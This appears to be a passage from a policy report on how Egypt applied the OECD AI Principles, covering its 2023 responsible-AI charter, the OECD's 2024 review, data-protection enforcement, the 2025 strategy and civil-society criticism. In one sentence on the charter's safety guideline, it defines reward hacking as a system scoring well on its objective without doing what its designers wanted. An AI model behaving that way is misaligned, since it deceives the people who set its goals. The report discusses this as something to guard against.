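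None of this answers the concern about AGI. Evidence that AI has created jobs so far reveals little about systems that people cannot control, and Egypt's choice of narrow AI does not affect what companies build elsewhere. The choice was a reasonable spending decision, since irrigation forecasts and Arabic language tools were more useful to Egypt than trying to compete with the largest laboratories. But the line between narrow and general AI has since blurred, because a single general-purpose language model can now do many of the tasks Radwan listed. A country that wants a say in global AI rules also needs a position on the most advanced systems, including those it won't build itself.

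### Radwan at the UN Environment Programme

At UNEP, Radwan speaks for a UN body, so her statements there are not evidence of Egyptian policy. Her main subject has become the environmental impact of AI. In an interview with UNRIC (2025), the UN's information centre for Western Europe, she said there were no agreed standards for what to measure, how to measure it, or how much impact is acceptable. She wanted measurements to cover the whole chain, from mining minerals for hardware to the water that cools data centres and the waste left behind. UNEP, France and the UN's telecommunications agency had just launched a Coalition for Sustainable AI to work on the problem.

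By July 2026 she had turned this into what she calls a balance equation. *Sustainable AI must balance environmental costs and societal benefits* (Radwan, 2026) weighs electricity, water, critical minerals and electronic waste against economic, social and environmental benefits. She considers AI sustainable only when both sides can be quantified and the benefits at least match the costs. She wants each use assessed this way, with some applications banned outright and others overseen more strictly, instead of blanket rules for the whole industry.

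The equation is hard to solve. Litres of water and tonnes of waste have no common unit with better climate monitoring, so someone has to decide what each is worth. A general-purpose model also serves thousands of uses, and any way of dividing the environmental impact of its training among them is partly arbitrary. A favourable total can also hide an unfair distribution, a problem that UN University researchers raise in *UN Secretary-General Launches AI Environmental Transparency Initiative* (2026). That initiative, which asks companies to publish comparable figures, would supply some of the data Radwan found missing in 2025.

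Radwan's language about risk has become more cautious. In 2022 she answered fears of AGI by pointing to the economic benefits of adoption. In 2025 she advised people not to fear AI but to "use it with caution", mainly because language models produce false information and consume resources. In 21st Century Business Herald's *UNEP Chief Digital Officer* (2026), an interview at China's World AI Conference, she said that AI could hardly be called helpful if it ultimately endangered humanity, and described her approach to governance as "caution first, steady progress second".

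Radwan's 2026 remark is weak evidence that she has changed her mind about catastrophic risk. It is conditional, and she did not mention AGI, explain how AI might endanger humanity or estimate how likely that is. The newspaper also prints the remark in two different wordings, so its exact phrasing deserves little weight. Her job has changed too, and an adviser building an AI industry has reasons to stress AI's benefits that an environmental official lacks. Her preference for judging AI one use at a time has not changed since 2021.

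She has also remained interested in poorer countries, though her model is now China. In the same interview, she praised China for showing that AI need not be prohibitively expensive, and said its cheaper hardware and smaller models could help developing countries.

### Egypt as a bridge

The OECD and the Rathenau Instituut both describe Egypt as a connecting point, but in different senses. The OECD calls it a "vital link between Africa, Europe, and the Middle East" in a sentence about the size of its economy. The Rathenau Instituut, in its introduction to the interview with Radwan, calls it a crossroads between continents, regions and cultural values. Radwan herself speaks of unifying Arab and African voices, which would make Egypt the head of a bloc more than a go-between. None of the three describes Egypt as a bridge between advanced economies and the Global South, although that idea is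 a natural extension of what they say.

Egypt has partly acted as a bridge between Africa and the OECD. In November 2024 it hosted members of the African Union's working group, the OECD, and representatives of Britain and the United States for three days of talks on implementing the continental strategy. Daily News Egypt reported that the OECD presented examples of good practice. An earlier session in Paris had supported the drafting of the strategy. In these cases ideas went from the OECD to Africa. There is no comparable example of an African or Arab position reaching the OECD through Egypt and changing one of its texts.

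Other governments have accepted Egypt as a convener and chair. On 31 July 2026, Arab states elected it to chair two of the six working groups in their new permanent committee on AI, including the one on AI governance, according to Egypt Independent's *Egypt wins chairmanship of AI governance, quantum computing working groups* (2026). The vote showed confidence in Egypt, but chairing a group does not entitle a government to speak for the group's members. Egypt also has strong rivals for influence. The Egyptian Gazette quotes the head of the Arab League as placing Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates among the world's top 20 countries in AI.

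No African or Arab government appears to have named Egypt as its representative on AI. When UNESCO's members negotiated the ethics text, a Kuwaiti chaired the meeting and a Namibian served as rapporteur. The African Union's Commission speaks for the continent, and ENA's *African Union Champions AI for Africa's Socioeconomic Transformation* describes its chair sharing a platform on AI with leaders from Rwanda, Kenya and Togo. At a development conference in Japan, iAfrica reported, even Egypt's planning minister, Rania Al-Mashat, said only that Egypt represents North Africa on the African Union's AI advisory group.

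## What Egypt did with the principles after 2021

### The Egyptian Charter for Responsible AI

In her 2021 article, Radwan expected Egypt to publish a charter that spring turning the OECD AI Principles into national guidelines. A year later she told Enterprise that it would appear in summer 2022. The National Council for AI launched it in April 2023, two years later than she had first expected. The *Egyptian Charter for Responsible AI* (2023) says that most international recommendations on AI are "non-binding and quite generic", so each country has to develop its own interpretation.

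The council meant the charter to send a signal to investors and to serve as a "soft launch" that would encourage citizens to demand more of AI and organisations to plan for its ethical problems. The 13 general guidelines apply to everyone and include a right to know when one is dealing with a machine, a right to challenge its decisions, and a rule that responsibility always lies with a person or organisation. The 16 implementation guidelines are mainly for those who build or run AI systems and cover matters such as pilot projects, risk management, consent for the use of data, and regular checks on systems in use.

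Several passages of the charter repeat the OECD's wording almost exactly, including those on challenging a decision and supporting workers who lose their jobs. The safety guideline copies the OECD's list of conditions a system should withstand and adds "reward hacking", where a system scores well on its objective without doing what its designers wanted. The charter required that people be able to modify, stop or retire a system a year before the OECD added its own clause on overriding AI systems. But it lets the owner decide who has that power, so it gives no outside body the means to order a shutdown.

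Two of the charter's implementation guidelines closely follow arguments Radwan had made in public. Foreign companies must train their models on local data and respect local customs and religious traditions. Government projects must begin with an impact assessment that covers environmental effects, much like the one she had proposed for every AI project. The charter does not name its authors, but she probably influenced both guidelines.

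The charter often uses the word "must" but sets no penalties and creates no office for complaints. Its main check on government projects is supervision by MCIT, which reports on them to a council chaired by its own minister. The council expected to revise the charter every year after a public consultation. *An Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Strategies in Egypt* (2026), by the Egyptian rights group Association for Freedom of Thought and Expression (AFTE), still cites version 1.0. It gives the review period as two years, and AFTE could find no information on any consultations.

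### The OECD's 2024 review

For its review, the OECD compared Egyptian policy with each of the ten principles and looked for gaps. Its analysts interviewed people online in 2022 and visited Egypt that November, so much of their evidence was more than a year old when the review came out. The listed interviewees include Radwan, officials from several ministries, academics and start-up managers, but no human-rights organisation.

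OECD staff wrote the review under the country programme with Egypt. This gave them a reason to be polite, so their criticisms are more credible than their praise.

Money was one of the main problems. The strategy had no public dedicated budget. Officials said they had set funds aside since 2020, but mostly for MCIT, and other ministries had no clear mandate to run AI projects. Each project needed its own approval and could stall even when it had a budget. The state's main research fund had issued two calls for AI projects, in 2019 and 2020, with grants of about $100,000 each, and then stopped.

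Researchers and start-ups also struggled to get enough computing power. Regulations made it harder to import specialised chips, and the Egyptian pound had lost about half its value against the dollar since early 2022. They could not always rent computers abroad, because some data could not legally leave the country, and Egypt had no domestic cloud service suited to training AI. Officials did not know how much suitable equipment the country had, so the OECD recommended an inventory.

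Only 1.8% of Egyptians had advanced digital skills, defined as being able to write a computer program. This was the lowest share among Arab states, although more than 56% of Egyptians had basic digital skills. The 1.8% figure indicates the supply of potential developers, not how many people can use AI. LinkedIn data for 2021 also showed more people with AI skills leaving Egypt than arriving. Start-up managers said that many graduates went abroad for doctorates and stayed, or worked remotely for foreign companies.

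The OECD found working projects as well. MCIT's Applied Innovation Centre had built a speech-transcription system for the courts and a tool that screens diabetics for eye disease. Radwan had explained to Enterprise that Egypt has 10 to 20 million diabetes patients and few eye doctors, so software that finds early damage in a photograph lets the patient's usual doctor act in time. The OECD was concerned that Egypt had no reliable way to expand such pilots.

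The review also recommended involving civil society and under-represented groups more. The government had consulted businesses, universities and technical experts on the strategy, but these are mostly people who build or buy AI. Their concerns differ from those of, for example, someone wrongly refused a benefit by an AI system.

### Privacy, from principle to enforcement

Principle 1.2 includes respect for privacy and data protection. Egypt's Personal Data Protection Law, passed in 2020 before the country adhered to the principles, gave people rights to see, correct and erase data about them. The charter relies on this law for its rules on consent. But in 2024 the OECD found that the government had not issued the regulations needed to enforce the law and that the planned regulator was not yet operating. The charter's privacy rules therefore had little legal force for AI developers.

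Egypt has since filled both gaps. According to *As the Compliance Deadline Nears* (2026), a paper from Masaar, an Egyptian group that works on technology and law, the ministry published the regulations on 1 November 2025, more than five years after the law. They took effect the next day, and organisations had until 1 November 2026 to comply. The regulator, the Personal Data Protection Center, now exists too. Farahat (2026), in *Towards responsible use of artificial intelligence in science and research*, credits the National Council for AI with establishing it in 2025, but Masaar traces its legal basis to the 2020 law.

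The penalties are substantial for a small company but minor for a large one. Veto's *Million-pound fine for denying people their data rights* (2026), an Arabic news report, gives the fine for unlawfully preventing people from exercising their rights as 100,000 to 1 million Egyptian pounds. The fine for unlawfully collecting data is 200,000 to 2 million pounds.

Licensing may be a bigger problem than the fines. Organisations need a licence or permit for regulated uses of personal data, and the law gives the Center 90 days to decide on a complete application. The regulations extended this to 90 working days, or about 18 weeks instead of 13. If the Center does not answer, the application counts as rejected. As Masaar argues, a company could meet every requirement and still lack a licence because of an administrative delay.

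The law became fully applicable in November 2026, but there is little evidence yet of enforcement. A legal update on Mondaq reports that the Center would expect "substantive and good faith compliance" once the grace period ended. Masaar's *‘Wasl’ Newsletter* (2026), published ten days after the deadline, does not mention an extension. El-Sayed's Arabic report of 4 November, *Personal Data Protection Center discusses institutions' readiness to apply the data protection law* (2026), does not mention one either. It describes a forum where the Center and companies discussed how to classify data and handle people's requests, but mentions no inspections or fines. The absence of cases means little so soon after the deadline, though it would be more worrying a year later.

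The Center's independence is also in doubt because it belongs to MCIT, the ministry that promotes AI and supervises the government's own AI projects. A regulator in that position may find it easier to fine a private clinic than to stop a ministry from misusing citizens' records.

### The second strategy and the 2026 guidelines

In January 2025 the National Council for AI released a second national strategy, which runs to 2030. Its six pillars are governance, technology, data, infrastructure, ecosystem and talent. The government reported its targets to the OECD in a database entry, *Egypt National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026). By 2030 the government wants 30,000 AI specialists, more than 250 start-ups, and at least 36% of the population using AI tools. It also wants the information and communications sector to contribute 7.7% of GDP, though that sector covers much more than AI.

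The strategy addresses several of the OECD's criticisms. The OECD had asked for targets and monitoring, and the government now plans to assess progress at least once a year against 89 indicators. It also plans an Arabic foundation model, a general-purpose model that developers can adapt to many tasks. Farahat describes plans for a research fund and more research centres, both of which the OECD had recommended. These were still plans in early 2026, and according to the database entry, nobody had yet evaluated the strategy.

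Open data had a similar gap between policy and practice. In September 2025 the council published a policy for releasing non-sensitive government data, which developers need to build local training sets. But according to AFTE, the government will not release any data under its open data strategy until Egypt has a data governance law and implementing regulations.

Egypt added two documents on AI governance in March 2026. According to *Guide to Egypt's National AI Governance Framework* (2026), the framework sorts AI systems into risk tiers and calls for a "dual-check" of high-risk systems, made up of an ethical impact assessment and a technical audit. It gives roles to a central policy body and to sector regulators. The framework is more practical than the charter because a hospital and a tourist app would no longer get the same general advice. But it is non-binding, so a developer who skips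 the audit breaks no enforceable rule.

The other document, *Egypt National Guidelines for Trustworthy and Responsible AI* (2026), is also non-binding. It is for everyone who develops or uses AI, from ministries to individuals, and covers malicious use, malfunctions and risks to society as a whole. It includes self-assessments to prepare organisations for future regulation.

The government also plans a sandbox, where developers can test AI systems under a regulator's supervision before wider release. The OECD had recommended one in 2024, and Digital Watch's *Egypt’s national AI strategy* lists it among the tools of the second strategy. Egypt has since signed an agreement with the UN Development Programme to develop it, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt and UNDP Partner to Advance Responsible AI Governance*. That article, which is undated, gives no opening date, budget or rules for stopping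 a failed test, so it is too early to tell how much the sandbox will improve safety.

*Egypt works with OECD on five-year national AI strategy* (Business Today Egypt, 8 September 2026) reported that the planning minister, Ahmed Rostom, had told an investment summit in Dubai that Egypt had begun work with the OECD on a national AI strategy. The announcement is puzzling because Egypt already had a strategy that ran to 2030. The report does not mention that strategy, and Rostom may have meant a successor, a revision or a separate plan for the economy. The planning ministry manages the OECD country programme, while MCIT leads AI policy, so the two ministries may also be describing overlapping work.

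### Criticism and the government's position

AFTE published the most detailed criticism of these policies on 3 July 2026. It objects to the government's aim of "rapid adoption", especially in the courts and in measuring public opinion. Under the strategy, the judiciary would use AI to provide legal assistance during trials and to assess cases against the law and earlier rulings. AFTE argues that these uses threaten the right to a fair trial. It also argues that software for measuring public opinion could become a surveillance tool in a country where the state already controls that opinion. Farahat, who is more favourable to the government, also lists "processing public opinion" and the classification of court cases among its priorities.

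The concern about surveillance is serious because a ministry can use software that sorts millions of posts by topic and mood both to learn which services people are unhappy with and to identify who is complaining. The charter's rules on consent do not resolve this concern, because they exempt data in the public domain.

The government's interest in automating court decisions dates from Radwan's time in office. In March 2022, Enterprise reported her account of the government's projects, which included work by MCIT and the justice ministry to speed up repetitive civil verdicts, such as those on alimony. AFTE is therefore less convincing when it presents the courts as a new area for AI in the second strategy. It also overstates the gap when it criticises the government for regulating generative AI but not neural networks, because modern generative models are neural networks.

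Its other main complaint is that the government consulted companies, technical experts and state bodies but left out parliament and civil society. Research ICT Africa, a policy research organisation, raises a similar concern. Moyo and Chetty, in *Decoding Egypt’s National AI Strategy through a Just AI Lens*, praise the second strategy's attention to infrastructure, skills and ethical regulation, but find that human rights safeguards, democratic participation and inclusive data governance need more work. Their analysis is undated but probably appeared in late 2025, because Research ICT Africa published a matching analysis of Zambia's strategy on 19 November that year.

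The government maintains that it consulted widely. In its entry in the OECD database, it reports public consultations on the strategy, but the groups it names are ministries, independent experts, companies, universities and the technical community. AFTE complains about nearly the same list, so the government's own account supports the criticism.

Egyptian officials told the OECD that a general AI law could discourage investment and burden small companies, and that existing laws were enough for the time being. The concern was reasonable, since Egypt had only 21 active AI start-ups in 2021. But the argument depended on existing laws working, and the data protection law was not working. The official position has since shifted. AFTE reports that the government is drafting an AI bill, and in Dubai Rostom called for clear legislation to ensure transparency and accountability.

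### How much followed from adherence

The charter is the clearest case of the OECD AI Principles influencing Egyptian policy, since it copies some of their wording. It is harder to show that adherence caused this influence. The principles are public, so any government can copy them, and Radwan was already planning the charter around the time Egypt adhered. Adherence may have made the plan harder to abandon as the deadlines passed, but there is no direct evidence of this.

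Adherence had even less influence on the privacy law, which Egypt passed before adhering and modelled on the European Union's data protection regulation. Egypt issued the law's regulations more than four and a half years after adhering, although the law had set a six-month deadline for them. The OECD's 2024 recommendation to act swiftly may have added some pressure. The OECD's review also discusses university AI programmes, research grants and the central bank's sandbox for financial technology under the relevant principles, but several of these began in 2018 or 2019, before Egypt adhered.

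The second strategy has a stronger connection to the OECD, because it appeared soon after the review and matches many of its recommendations. But that influence came through the country programme, which Egypt could probably have agreed to without adhering to the AI Recommendation. In its first strategy, Egypt had also planned a new phase of AI policy from 2024. The risk tiers in the 2026 framework resemble the European Union's AI Act more than the OECD AI Principles, which have no tiers.

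Other African countries developed similar policies without adhering. An OECD table from April 2026 lists at least 15 besides Egypt with a national AI strategy, and at most one of them had adhered by June 2025. Mauritius adopted its strategy in 2018, before the OECD AI Principles existed. *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (Onunwa and Shehu, 2025) compared 20 African countries and gave its highest scores to Egypt and Ethiopia, although Ethiopia had not adhered by the end of 2023. It also found that few of the countries had attached budgets, laws or monitoring to their strategies. Egypt would therefore very likely have had an AI strategy and some ethical guidelines without adhering, although the guidelines might have borrowed less of the OECD's language.
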